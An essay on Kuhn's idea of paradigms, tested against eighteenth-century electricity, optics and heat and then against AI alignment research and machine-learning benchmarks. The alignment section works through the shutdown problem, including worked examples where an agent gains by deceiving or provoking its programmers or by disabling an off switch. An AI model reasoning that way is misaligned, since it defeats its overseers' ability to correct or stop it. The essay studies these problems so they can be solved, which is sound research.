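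Coulomb relied on Aepinus's idea that every particle of fluid acts on every other at a distance. Kuhn nearly concedes this when he says that only people with a "subsequent paradigm" could see what the pan-balance measurements had shown.

Still, Home agrees that Franklin's theory won rapid and widespread acceptance. According to Home, electricians now generally accepted for the first time that an electrified body had either gained something from elsewhere or lost something to somewhere else. They could agree on this while disagreeing about how the fluid produced its forces. Franklin's analysis of the Leyden jar is therefore a very good candidate for a paradigm in the sense of a solved problem that other people can copy, although he did not give the field a complete theory.

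The jar itself also deserves some of the credit. Sara Schechner calls it arguably the most important instrument for electrical experiments in the second half of the century. Nollet could use one as well as Franklin could, so the rival schools had to explain the same striking effect. Because it was hard to explain, whoever succeeded gained an advantage.

As Kuhn's student, John L. Heilbron wrote an unpublished paper that Kuhn used for his account of the schools. In *Franklin's physics*, Heilbron (1976) mentions that contemporaries called Franklin the "Kepler of Electricity" and Alessandro Volta its Newton. These comparisons suggest, though only weakly, that they thought the decisive work came after Franklin. Heilbron considers Franklin one of the most important natural philosophers of the age, whether or not he deserved such titles.

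Wilson (2023), in *The Great Instauration of the Eighteenth Century*, instead attributes the century's advances in electricity, chemistry and the mathematical parts of physics to an international community that new institutions and especially new publications had made possible. Its members kept refining their questions and techniques in response to what they found. Franklin's letters partly support this. He began his experiments after Peter Collinson, a Fellow of the Royal Society, sent a glass tube with instructions to the library company in Philadelphia. Watson's publications reached him there, and he learned from one of them that a Dr Bevis had made panes of glass give shocks before Franklin did. Electricians were therefore exchanging results across the Atlantic before they shared a theory. That may be one reason Franklin's theory spread so fast, but it can't explain why electricians preferred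 it to Nollet's, since Nollet published too.

### The five tests

| Test | About 1745 | About 1780 |
|---|---|---|
| One community or rival schools | Several schools, whose members mostly read each other | One main community, with Nollet's school nearly gone |
| Shared exemplars | Each school has its own favourite effect | Franklin's analysis of the Leyden jar |
| Puzzles with assured solutions and agreed rules | Hardly any, since the schools disagree about which effects matter | Many problems about charge and capacity, with the law of force soon to follow |
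| Foundations taken for granted | No | Largely, although the number of fluids is still in dispute |
| Results that other groups build on | Occasionally, as with conduction | Regularly |

The plate of air is good evidence that electricians used Franklin's analysis as an exemplar, because someone solved this new problem by treating air as Franklin had treated glass. The dispute over the number of fluids does not count against the field, since it did not delay anyone's work.

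Electricity did not pass all five tests at once. By the 1750s many electricians shared an exemplar, though Nollet still opposed Franklin's theory. Nobody could yet measure the force between two charges well enough to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so in 1760 the field would have done badly on puzzles, though fairly well on exemplars. The rules for judging solutions came mostly from the instruments and measurements of the following decades.

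## Optics before Newton and heat before Black

Kuhn's own first illustration of the preparadigmatic period is the study of light. In *The Route to Normal Science*, he writes that at no time between remote antiquity and the end of the seventeenth century did people share one view of what light is. Most writers followed some version of Epicurus, Aristotle or Plato. Kuhn describes three main schools. He doesn't list the observations that each of them favoured, but the ancient writers' arguments give a fair idea:

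- Some thought that bodies give off particles. Epicurus held that thin films of atoms constantly leave the surfaces of things and enter the eye. This explained why we see an object's shape and colour together, but not how the film from a mountain could fit through a pupil.
- Others thought that an object changes the medium between itself and the eye. Aristotle pointed out that nobody can see an object that touches the eye, which makes sense if sight depends on the air or water in between.
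- Others again thought that something leaves the eye and interacts with the medium. Plato described a gentle fire that flows out of the eye and joins with daylight, which explained why we can't see at night. Euclid, who wrote of straight rays leaving the eye, could explain why distant things look small, since they take up a smaller angle at the eye.

According to Kuhn, Newton's *Opticks* (1704) gave optics its first almost universally accepted paradigm. Newton let sunlight fall on a prism, which spread it into a band of colours. When he sent one of those colours through a second prism, it bent by an amount specific to that colour and did not spread into further colours. He concluded that sunlight is a mixture of rays that bend by different amounts, and that a prism separates them. Others could repeat these experiments and design new ones like them.

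The book also suggested, mostly in questions at the end, that light consists of material particles. Kuhn treats this as the main lesson eighteenth-century physicists took from it. They looked for the pressure such particles should exert on solid bodies, which the early wave theorists had not done.

### The older tradition in optics

Later in the same chapter, Kuhn names geometrical optics, along with ancient statics and dynamics, as a rare exception in which facts collected with little help from theory were clear enough to produce a first paradigm. Geometrical optics studies the paths of rays, and people can do it without settling what light is, which is the subject of physical optics. A ray leaves a flat mirror at the same angle at which it arrived, whether it is travelling towards the eye or away from it. Ancient writers who believed that rays come out of the eye could therefore work out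 correctly where a reflection would appear.

Historians have since found much more continuity than this. Lindberg's *Theories of Vision from Al-kindi to Kepler* (1981) follows the study of sight from the ancient theories through the Islamic world and medieval Europe to Johannes Kepler. Its central figure is Ibn al-Haytham, an eleventh-century mathematician whom Latin readers called Alhacen. He held that every point on a visible object sends light in all directions and that some of this light enters the eye. Each point on the front of the eye then receives light from every point on the object, which should produce a blur. He answered that we see only by the rays that meet the eye at right angles, because the others bend and are too weak. Each point on the object sends just one such ray, so the eye receives the points in their proper order.

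Kepler gave a different answer in 1604. He argued that all the rays entering the pupil contribute to the image, and that the lens focuses those from each point of the object onto one point on the retina. He called his book a supplement to Witelo, a thirteenth-century writer who had followed Ibn al-Haytham. *What is the History of Medieval Optics Really About?* quotes Lindberg's conclusion that Kepler was more skilful than anyone before him but kept "the basic aims and criteria" that Ibn al-Haytham had established. If Lindberg is right, Kepler inherited both a puzzle and the standards for judging a solution, and solved it better, which is very close to normal science.

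Other historians consider Kepler's work a radical break with the medieval tradition. That view does not support Kuhn much either, because he holds that only a field that already has a paradigm can have a revolution, and Kepler's would have come a century before the *Opticks*.

Kuhn took his evidence for the rival schools from a 1956 history of light by Vasco Ronchi, whose general approach Lindberg later criticised. Kuhn could still reply that Ibn al-Haytham's followers agreed about how people see but did not persuade everyone else about what light is, which philosophers disputed until Newton. Kuhn describes the later changes of view, such as the move from particles to waves, as revolutions from one shared paradigm to another. His picture of rival schools seems about right for the philosophers before Newton but wrong for the mathematicians who studied sight.

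### Bacon's hot things

The study of heat started out much more like Kuhn's morass of facts. In *Novum Organum* (1620) Francis Bacon listed things that are hot, among them the sun's rays, flames, boiling liquids, damp hay, quicklime sprinkled with water, the insides of animals and fresh horse dung. He included herbs that taste hot. He also reported that slightly warm water freezes more easily than very cold water, which Kuhn cites as a claim that nobody can now confirm. (Physicists still argue about a version of it.)

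Bacon wanted to find what all hot things have in common, and he concluded that heat is a kind of motion. This is closer to the modern view than much of what chemists believed over the next two centuries, but it didn't give his readers a problem to work on next. They had no way to measure the heat a dung heap produces, and no idea what would count as explaining that heat.

*Heat* (Fenby, 1987) describes how the Accademia del Cimento, a small group of experimenters in Florence, weighed hot and cold objects in the mid-seventeenth century to see whether heat has mass. In 1667 the group dropped molten tin into water and measured how much the water warmed. A hundred years after the group began, some thermometers carried more than a dozen different scales, and most writers were still vague about what the instrument measured. Even with thermometers, they did not clearly separate how hot a body is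 from how much heat it contains.

### Black's two kinds of measurement

Joseph Black, who taught chemistry at Glasgow and later at Edinburgh, distinguished the quantity of heat from its intensity. Objects left in the same room all reach the same temperature. Herman Boerhaave, an influential Dutch physician and chemist, inferred from this that a cubic foot of any material in the room must contain the same amount of heat. Black replies in *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry* that this inference confuses the two, and that an experiment Boerhaave himself described shows why.

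Black gives an example in numbers. Suppose that someone mixes water at 100 degrees with an equal volume of mercury at 150 degrees. Had both been water, the mixture would have ended up at 125. With mercury it reaches only 120. The water has gained 20 degrees and the mercury has lost 30, though the heat that one gained is the heat that the other lost. If c is the heat needed to warm a given volume by one degree, then

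20 × c(water) = 30 × c(mercury),

so mercury needs only two-thirds as much heat as the same volume of water. (The modern figure is a little under half.) Many people had expected it to need about 13 times as much, because it is about 13 times as dense. Black called this property a body's capacity for heat. Later writers called it specific heat, although they usually compared equal weights.

The same idea explained an older result. George Martine, a Scottish doctor, had put equal volumes of water and mercury in front of a fire and found that the mercury warmed almost twice as fast. Black could now say that both had received heat at the same rate and that the mercury needed less of it to warm by the same amount.

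Black also discovered that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat without getting any warmer, and he called this heat latent. When he began lecturing at Glasgow in 1757, people believed that ice at its melting point needed very little extra heat to become water. Black objected that snow would then melt almost at once in a thaw and cause terrible floods, but it can last for weeks.

One of his experiments is easy to follow in modern units. Take 1 kg of ice at 0 °C and 1 kg of water at 80 °C. If melting took almost no heat, the mixture would settle halfway between the two temperatures, at 40 °C. But melting 1 kg of ice takes about 334 kilojoules. Each kilogram of water gives up about 4.2 kilojoules for every degree that it cools, so 1 kg of water cooling from 80 °C to 0 °C supplies

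4.2 × 80 = 336 kilojoules.

Black added ice to an equal quantity of water at 176 °F (80 °C) and reported that the resulting liquid was no hotter than water about to freeze. Cooling 1 kg of water from 80 °C to 0 °C releases just enough heat to melt 1 kg of ice at 0 °C, which leaves about 2 kg of water at 0 °C.

The method works at other temperatures. For equal weights, let T be the starting temperature of the hot water and f the final temperature, both in degrees Celsius. The hot water loses T − f degrees and the melted ice gains f, so the heat that went into melting is

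L = (T − f) − f = T − 2f,

measured in degrees of warming for the same weight of water. According to Fenby, Black found that boiling water and ice gave a mixture at 50 °F, or 10 °C. This makes L equal to 100 − 20 = 80 again.

Black also obtained nearly the same figure without mixing anything, by hanging ice and ice-cold water in a warm room. The water warmed by about 14 °F an hour, while the ice took about ten hours to melt. If both absorbed heat at the same rate, melting the ice took as much heat as warming the same weight of water by 140 °F, or 78 °C. Fenby calculates that the average of Black's results is within about 2 per cent of the modern value.

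Freezing releases this heat again, which explained a strange observation by Daniel Fahrenheit. Still water can cool several degrees below its freezing point without freezing. If someone then shakes it, part of it suddenly turns to ice and the thermometer rises to 32 °F. By Black's figures, about one-eighteenth of the water has to freeze to warm the whole by 8 °F, and he noticed that only a small part froze.

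### Puzzles about caloric

Many people in the later eighteenth century thought of heat as a weightless fluid, which Lavoisier and his colleagues named caloric. Black inclined to this view but insisted that people could measure heat without knowing what it is. His work left others many similar measurements to make, such as how much heat each substance absorbs when it melts or boils and how much it needs to warm by one degree. Whewell reports that, in Black's comparison, a kettle came to the boil in four minutes and took another twenty to boil dry, so turning the water into steam used about five times as much heat as bringing it to the boil. Black and his assistant William Irvine measured the heat needed to melt beeswax, spermaceti and tin. A table of specific heats came out in 1780.

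Irvine then proposed an explanation of latent heat. He supposed that water simply has a larger capacity for heat than ice, so that when ice melts it needs more heat to stay at the same temperature. His theory allowed people to calculate absolute zero, the temperature at which a body contains no heat at all. Suppose that the freezing point is θ degrees Fahrenheit above absolute zero, and that ice has c times the capacity of water. Water at its freezing point then contains θ units of heat and ice contains cθ. The difference is the latent heat, 144 units, so

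θ = 144 / (1 − c).

If c is 0.9, absolute zero is 1,440 degrees below freezing, or about −1,400 °F. The chemist Johan Gadolin obtained roughly this value. Adair Crawford, a physician who had attended Irvine's lectures, got −1,500 °F from measurements on gases and thought the agreement strongly supported the theory.

Fenby considers the agreement an accident. The answer is so sensitive to c that a value of 0.85 would have moved the estimate of absolute zero by 480 degrees. (The true value is about −460 °F.) Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace made five estimates of their own, which disagreed. They calculated that errors of no more than a fortieth in their specific heats could explain the disagreement, so they decided that the results counted neither for nor against the theory. Finding absolute zero was a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, at least for people who accepted Irvine's assumptions,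 because they expected an answer and knew that every pair of substances had to give the same one.

Lavoisier and Laplace also used latent heat for measurement. In the winter of 1782–83 they put hot objects, chemical reactions and a guinea pig inside a container packed with ice, and measured the heat each gave off by weighing the melted ice.

All this looks like normal science, but it did not begin with the victory of one school. People still disagreed about whether heat was a fluid or a motion. Crawford accepted Irvine's theory, but Black did not. Black published nothing on heat, and his ideas spread through his teaching, an apparently unauthorised 1770 account of his lectures, and other people's books. People also took up the subject for different reasons. James Watt wanted better steam engines, Crawford wanted to know how animals stay warm, and Lavoisier was working on combustion. They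 shared methods and some results, but it is doubtful whether they were one community.

### Subjects are not communities

In his 1969 postscript, Kuhn says that a paradigm primarily governs a group of people rather than a subject. He admits that his book had treated "physical optics", "electricity" and "heat" as if they must be the names of communities because they are the names of subjects. Historians had repeatedly told him that this was usually wrong. Even physics had no community of its own until the middle of the nineteenth century, when parts of mathematics and of experimental natural philosophy merged.

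Kuhn uses this to answer critics who cited the continuing disputes about the nature of matter as evidence that he exaggerated how far scientists agree. He replies that until about 1920 no community had matter as its own subject, though many groups used theories of matter as tools. The same reply would cover the disputes about the nature of heat. But Kuhn's defenders could explain away any disagreement by saying that the people involved belonged to different communities, and then no disagreement would count against him. The reply works only if historians can identify the communities without looking at what their members agreed on.

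In his 1976 essay *Mathematical versus Experimental Traditions in the Development of Physical Science*, Kuhn divided the physical sciences into two traditions. The classical sciences, such as astronomy, mechanics and optics, went back to antiquity and used mathematics. The sciences he called Baconian, including electricity, magnetism, chemistry and the study of heat, were new in the seventeenth century, relied on instruments and experiments, and had closer ties to the crafts. Kuhn thought the two traditions met briefly in Newton's work but remained distinct well into the nineteenth century.

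This fits heat well but is awkward for optics, which was the book's first example of a science without a paradigm but is listed in the essay among the sciences that had matured in antiquity. Pickstone (2016), in *From Structures and Tensions in Science to Configurational Histories*, admires the essay but notes that it barely discusses a third tradition, natural philosophy, which explained things from first principles. This matters for optics because the people who argued over the nature of light were largely natural philosophers.

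Klein (2016), in *Kuhn in the Cold War*, is more critical. She reads the essay as a compromise between historians who thought that technology and the economy had shaped early modern science and those who thought that scholars had changed it by themselves. Kuhn accepted outside influence on the Baconian sciences, but called them "underdeveloped" before the nineteenth century and, except for chemistry, the work of amateurs. Klein also doubts that the concepts of paradigm, anomaly and crisis apply to this kind of experimental work at all. Black's successors clearly modelled new measurements on his, which is some evidence that the concept of a paradigm does apply.

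Optics shows why Kuhn wanted to identify the community before looking for its paradigm. Whether optics had a paradigm in 1600 depends on which group is meant. The mathematicians who studied sight had shared texts and a shared problem, while the philosophers who argued about light had no agreed starting point. "AI alignment" also names a subject rather than a community, so the first step is to find out which groups work on it and whether they learn from the same examples.

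## Whether rival alignment schools each start from scratch

Three groups of alignment researchers recognise and have worked on the same problem, that a capable AI system may have reason to resist shutdown. Stephen Omohundro gave the basic argument in 2008. An agent with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off even if it doesn't value its own survival.

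The groups approach the problem differently:

- Researchers in agent foundations look for a formal theory of goal-directed agents, and here for a definition of an agent that accepts correction. Much of this work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- Researchers who study assistance games, including Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, design machines to help a person whose preferences they don't fully know.
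- Researchers in prosaic alignment, an approach that Paul Christiano proposed in 2016, assume that present techniques will lead to general AI if people scale them up far enough. As AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* explains, they can therefore try out their methods on existing systems.

In a philosophy seminar paper applying Kuhn to AI safety, Eleni Angelou wrote that the same three were the field's main directions as of 2022.

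### An agent that accepts correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. They study a simplified case in which the agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for the agent's normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent meets five conditions:

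1. It shuts down if they press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal work.

The obvious method is to apply the first utility function if nobody presses the button and the second if somebody does. An example shows why this is hard to get right. Normal work is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down after a press is worth c, and the programmers have a 50 per cent chance of pressing the button. The agent can also deceive them, which cuts that chance to 10 per cent, or provoke them, which raises it to 90 per cent. Either takes effort, which reduces the value of normal work to 9.

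| What the agent does | Expected value | c = 5 | c = 10 | c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on honestly | 5 + 0.5c | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Deceives the programmers | 8.1 + 0.1c | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Provokes the programmers | 0.9 + 0.9c | 5.4 | 9.9 | 14.4 |

The agent does best by deceiving the programmers if c is too low, and by provoking them, perhaps through deliberate harm, if c is too high. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. In this example, the agent does best by being honest for any c between 7.75 and 10.25. If these tricks didn't reduce the agent's utility, only c = 10 would remove the incentive to use them, because the agent would then be indifferent to whether anyone pressed the button.

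Stuart Armstrong at Oxford had already proposed a way to produce this indifference, which *Utility indifference* calls the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem. He added a correction to the value of shutting down, equal to the best value the agent could expect from normal work minus the best it could expect from shutdown. If those values are 10 and 3, the correction is 7. The programmers can't set the correction in advance because they can't foresee the best plans available to the agent.

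Even perfect indifference isn't enough, because an indifferent agent may have no reason to maintain equipment that it would use only during a shutdown, or to make sure that it receives the right instruction. Arbital's article, also titled *Utility indifference*, therefore adds the condition that the AI should want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that demonstrably met all five of their conditions, and described the problem as wide open.

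### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead makes the machine uncertain about what people want. A robot considering an action on a human's behalf can act at once, bypassing her off switch; switch itself off; or tell her its plan and wait for her to press the switch or let it go ahead. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for her, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her.

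Suppose that the action is worth +10 or −8 to her with equal chance, and that she knows which. The robot's options have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Waiting for her decision: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one.

Waiting is better than the next best option by 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this difference Δ and show that, if the human is rational,

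Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)},

where U is what the action is worth to her. The first term is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching off, here 5. The second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting, here 4. Neither can be negative, for the same reason that free information never makes a rational person's decision worse on average.

This works only if the human's use of the switch carries information. If the human pressed it at random half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random press to lightning.

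Several assumptions support the result:

- The robot really is trying to benefit the human.
- It is uncertain about what the action is worth to her, and its beliefs about this are reasonably accurate.
- She knows what the robot plans to do, and her choices are a fairly good guide to what is best for her.
- Her decision is the robot's only source of further information about her preferences.
- Waiting costs nothing, and there is only one decision to make.

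If the third assumption is relaxed, whether the robot should wait depends heavily on the human's judgement. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the action is worth, then waiting is worth 5(1 − e) − 4e = 5 − 9e. This is more than 1, the value of acting at once, as long as she is wrong less than 44 per cent of the time, so the robot can defer to someone quite unreliable. But if the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.1 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 9.9e, so it should wait only if she is wrong less than about 4 per cent of the time.

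Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a subtler model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Their example is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car can determine what it should do and he can't.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which reworks the model so that Nature moves first and decides what the action is worth, describes the original result as a fine balance. A robot that is too certain has less incentive to let an irrational person switch it off, while one too uncertain defers but is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find that the loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions available, which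 is worrying if the idea is to be applied to a general-purpose system.

### What the schools say against each other

Soares and colleagues objected to relying on uncertainty a year before the off-switch paper appeared. They argued that an agent can be uncertain about what is good and still have a fixed method for finding out, which it would resist any attempt to correct. In their example, programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to steer it by expressing dissatisfaction. The AI would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but Soares and colleagues expected it to resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

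A related problem arises in the off-switch game if the robot can find out for itself whether the action is worth +10 or −8. It could then act only in the good case, which is worth 5 on average. Deferring to a human who makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time is worth only 4.1, so the robot should disable the switch, investigate and then decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is serious because a more capable system would have more ways to learn about people without asking them.

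Christiano's complaint was more practical. In 2016 he wrote that researchers had no way to use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, to make a system carry out human wishes instead of maximising some easily calculated reward. If so, an engineer can't learn from a proof about an ideal robot that is uncertain about human preferences how to train a neural network to be like that robot. He thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that general AI would arrive without fundamentally new ideas, and that this was enough to justify starting with existing systems.

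A researcher in this tradition would train an existing system to comply with shutdown requests, test whether it does, and change the training if it doesn't. Some people at MIRI thought that aligning such systems was probably infeasible and that researchers first needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that nobody had a rigorous argument that it was infeasible, since it is hard to show that no solution exists. He added that if it is infeasible, people need to know, because they would then have to coordinate to avoid building such systems.

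*Corrigibility* also contains an objection to this sort of training, although it discusses penalties in a utility function. If programmers penalise an agent for manipulating them, it still has a reason to look for kinds of manipulation that their definition doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a refrigerating element to fix a toaster that burns bread. Soares later argued that once a system becomes generally capable, its abilities will extend to new situations much better than its alignment will. If he is right, tests on weaker systems would provide little evidence about generally capable ones, which matter most.

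Alignment researchers disagree partly about what they are trying to build. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano wants aligned systems that can compete with unaligned ones, whereas MIRI is more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities. A proposal that makes a system safe but much less useful might therefore meet MIRI's standard but not his.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, has suggested a way to compare such proposals. He reduces the alignment problem to "make AIs well-behaved" and points out that every solution assumes some answer to what "AIs" and "well-behaved" mean. On the shutdown problem, the three schools give roughly these answers:

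| School | The AI | Good behaviour | A solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | An agent that maximises expected utility and can plan around its programmers | Meeting all five conditions | A definition with proofs |
| Assistance games | A machine that serves a person and is uncertain what she wants | Deferring when her choice is likely to be better than its own | A model in which the machine does best by deferring |
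| Prosaic alignment | A scaled-up version of present systems | Doing what people intend while remaining competitive | A training method that works on real systems |

### What they have in common

The first two schools did not develop in isolation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their game as similar in spirit to the shutdown problem and explain how their result differs. Both groups cite Omohundro. Both also assume agents that maximise expected utility, which is why their dispute can be so precise.

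Other people have since built on the 2015 paper. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends AI systems that want people to shut them down and tries to answer Soares and colleagues' worry that such systems would manipulate people into doing so. Later theorems on the shutdown problem extend the ones in *Corrigibility*. A more recent proposal is to train agents that have preferences only between outcomes of the same length. Such an agent might prefer a productive year to an unproductive one but have no preference between running for one year and running for two. Under some further conditions, it would ignore the probability of being shut down early when choosing what to do, so it would not give anything up to change that probability. This proposal combines an idea from decision theory with the training methods of prosaic alignment.

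A small tradition has therefore grown up around the shutdown problem, which works somewhat like an exemplar even though nobody has solved it. It is less clear whether agent foundations as a whole could have a paradigm. Alex and Elizabeth, in *Empirical vs mathematical joints of nature*, point out that the subject is more like mathematics than science. They suggest that a branch of mathematics could have a paradigm if people generally agreed that a set of methods solved its problems. On the shutdown problem, researchers share some methods but don't yet agree that they work. Dovetail describes many of its research problems as "deconfusion" or as finding definitions, which suggests that much of the work is still on foundations.

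Evidence about the wider field is patchy, and none of it measures the three schools directly. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises a 2022 survey by Kirchner and colleagues, who used data analysis to find five clusters in the alignment literature. One was foundational work on agency and decision-making. Another covered agents that act in an environment, and grouped assistance games with reward learning and adversarial training. A third covered systems that are not agents, including research on language models, interpretability and scalable oversight, which means supervising a system on tasks that people find hard to check. A fourth covered extracting human values.

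These clusters don't match the schools very well. They group papers by subject, and the last section showed that a subject may not have a community of its own. The survey, from 2022, also predates much of the research on language models.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied collaboration across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to label papers and authors as safety, ethics or mixed, and report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors from the same side. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety authors alone and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors.

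The divide may be smaller than it sounds, because those three percentages are consistent with each other if the calculation leaves out mixed authors, who made up 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers. The divide is also between safety and ethics rather than among the three schools. Much of the argument between those schools takes place in preprints and forum posts, which the data leave out, so the data can't show whether the schools collaborate.

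The schools share only part of their vocabulary. "Corrigible" has a fairly stable meaning among people who work on shutdown, but the meaning of "alignment" varies even within a single discipline. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) analyses 281 papers on language technology and tries to label what each proposes aligning systems to. Some were too vague or ambiguous for reading and labelling to settle this, so the survey also had to analyse their topics automatically.

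Courses could give newcomers shared exemplars, but a course can also teach the schools side by side without providing any. Stanford offered an introductory course on alignment in 2022 and planned an advanced one for 2023.

### Whether the work adds up

Shimi thinks alignment is not paradigmatic in Kuhn's sense. He says readers usually have to place a new Alignment Forum post by who wrote it. In complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers, readers can place a paper by the kind of result it contains.

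He would rather let several paradigms coexist, while people keep examining their assumptions, than have everyone adopt one. If the field organised itself around an abstract idea such as agency, it could take decades or even centuries to understand that idea, and if it fixed one definition of the problem now, it might fix the wrong one. *No one size fit all epistemic strategy* adds that many scientific advances depended on pluralism, whereas Kuhn more or less defines a mature science by its single paradigm. These are good reasons not to choose a paradigm by decree. But Kuhn thought that a paradigm wins because it solves problems better than its rivals, and a field could wait for that to happen without choosing a paradigm in advance.

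Angelou was keener on a single paradigm and argued that reaching normal science is one requirement for solving alignment. She found no agreement on concepts or standards, and noted that researchers admitted they were fundamentally confused about agency. She compared the field to alchemy before it became chemistry, because both sought something that nobody had yet made and expected it to transform human life. She thought the field would probably overcome its difficulties soon, partly because so many students were joining it, though rival schools can attract students too.

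Nate Soares, first author of *Corrigibility*, complains more specifically that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding skilled people to a team doesn't finish the job proportionately sooner. In his experience, a talented newcomer with an original vision usually starts a new direction instead of speeding up anyone else's. This resembles Kuhn's description of writers who rebuild their field from its foundations.

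One reply is that work in some agendas does build on earlier work. Several groups work on mechanistic interpretability and several on scalable oversight, and both areas have grown quickly. On this view, a direction that someone has pursued for years without anyone joining may just not be very productive. The reply also includes a prediction that the risks will become clearer as AI improves, so that theoretical work will turn into experiments that more people can share.

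The reply is right that people in these areas use each other's methods. But it concedes that Soares values those areas less, and he could answer that many people are making progress on the wrong problem. Whether alignment work is cumulative therefore depends partly on what counts as progress, which the schools disagree about.

### Since language models

When Soares and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had an AI system that could plausibly resist its programmers, and the off-switch game did not describe any particular machine, so each school could choose the hypothetical agent that suited its methods. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* complained that many of the roughly 300 alignment researchers were still doing "blue-sky theory" that was fairly disconnected from machine learning models.

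All three schools can now study language models. Electricians were in a similar position after the Leyden jar gave Franklin and Nollet the same effect to explain. This common subject has helped prosaic alignment most, because developers did build much more capable systems by scaling up familiar techniques. People can now watch how a trained system responds to a shutdown command instead of only proving what an ideal one would do.

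The comparison with the jar is imperfect because everyone agreed that a theory of electricity had to explain the jar, whereas alignment researchers disagree about how much they can learn from language models about the more capable systems they are worried about. Someone might think that a method that aligns today's systems will work on any later one, or that its success today is no evidence that it will. Most researchers are somewhere between these extremes, and two of them can accept the same experimental result and still disagree about whether it is progress on alignment.

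*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* is relatively pessimistic. It argues that the fastest way to build more powerful systems probably won't reveal much about how they work, and that the prospects for aligning systems smarter than people are dim without a "science of artificial minds". It still calls for new foundations, even though researchers now have real systems to study.

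None of the schools starts entirely from scratch. Agent foundations comes closest, since its researchers are still looking for definitions, but even they take expected utility from decision theory. Researchers working on assistance games rebuild less, since they keep the usual mathematics of rational agents but drop the assumption that the agent knows its own objective. Prosaic alignment researchers rebuild least, because they take their models, training methods and much of their experimental practice from machine learning. They can publish without defending any of that, though they still have to explain why results on present systems should hold for much more capable ones.

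## Benchmark-driven machine learning as normal science

The experimental practice that prosaic alignment researchers take from machine learning relies heavily on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, on which people compare AI systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives it four parts. For MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits, they are:

- a learning problem, which is to identify the digit in an image
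- a dataset, split into images for training and images for evaluation
- a metric, the share of evaluation images that a model gets right
- a public leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores.

Researchers split the dataset because a program can do well on its training images without learning anything useful. A program that only stored each training image with its label would get all of those images right, but it would have to guess on new ones, and with ten digits it would be right about 10 per cent of the time. Statisticians therefore advised keeping the evaluation data locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet, where anyone could keep adjusting a model until its score went up. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning", because they worked even though they shouldn't have.

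### From speech recognition to ImageNet

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace this routine to the failure of an older way of doing AI. They interviewed 45 people and analysed 90,000 papers. On their account, AI researchers from the 1950s to the 1980s formed groups much like Kuhn's rival schools. John McCarthy wanted machines to reason by formal logic, Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together, and Frank Rosenblatt built networks of artificial neurons. The groups could not agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant, and McCarthy admitted that they had "separate empires" and didn't talk to each other enough. The groups mostly demonstrated their ideas on toy problems, and DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the leading figures with few conditions until the funding dried up in the late 1980s.

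Speech recognition had earlier lost most of its funding. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote in 1969 that it attracted money much as schemes for turning water into gasoline did. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a contest. Each team would build a program to transcribe recordings it had not been given before. The most accurate program would win the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods.

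DARPA held the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a rule-based system, and BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, which uses statistics from recorded speech to find the most probable words. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly, and a year later, with five more teams taking part, it beat the rule-based system easily. The scoring was crude because it ignored which words mattered most, but the results settled a years-long dispute.

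One researcher complained that DARPA's contests were like being in first grade again. But Campolo (2025) reports in *State-of-the-Art* that people who had objected to the tests were soon testing themselves as often as they could. Mark Liberman, a linguist who has written about this history, called the cycle of training and testing addictive.

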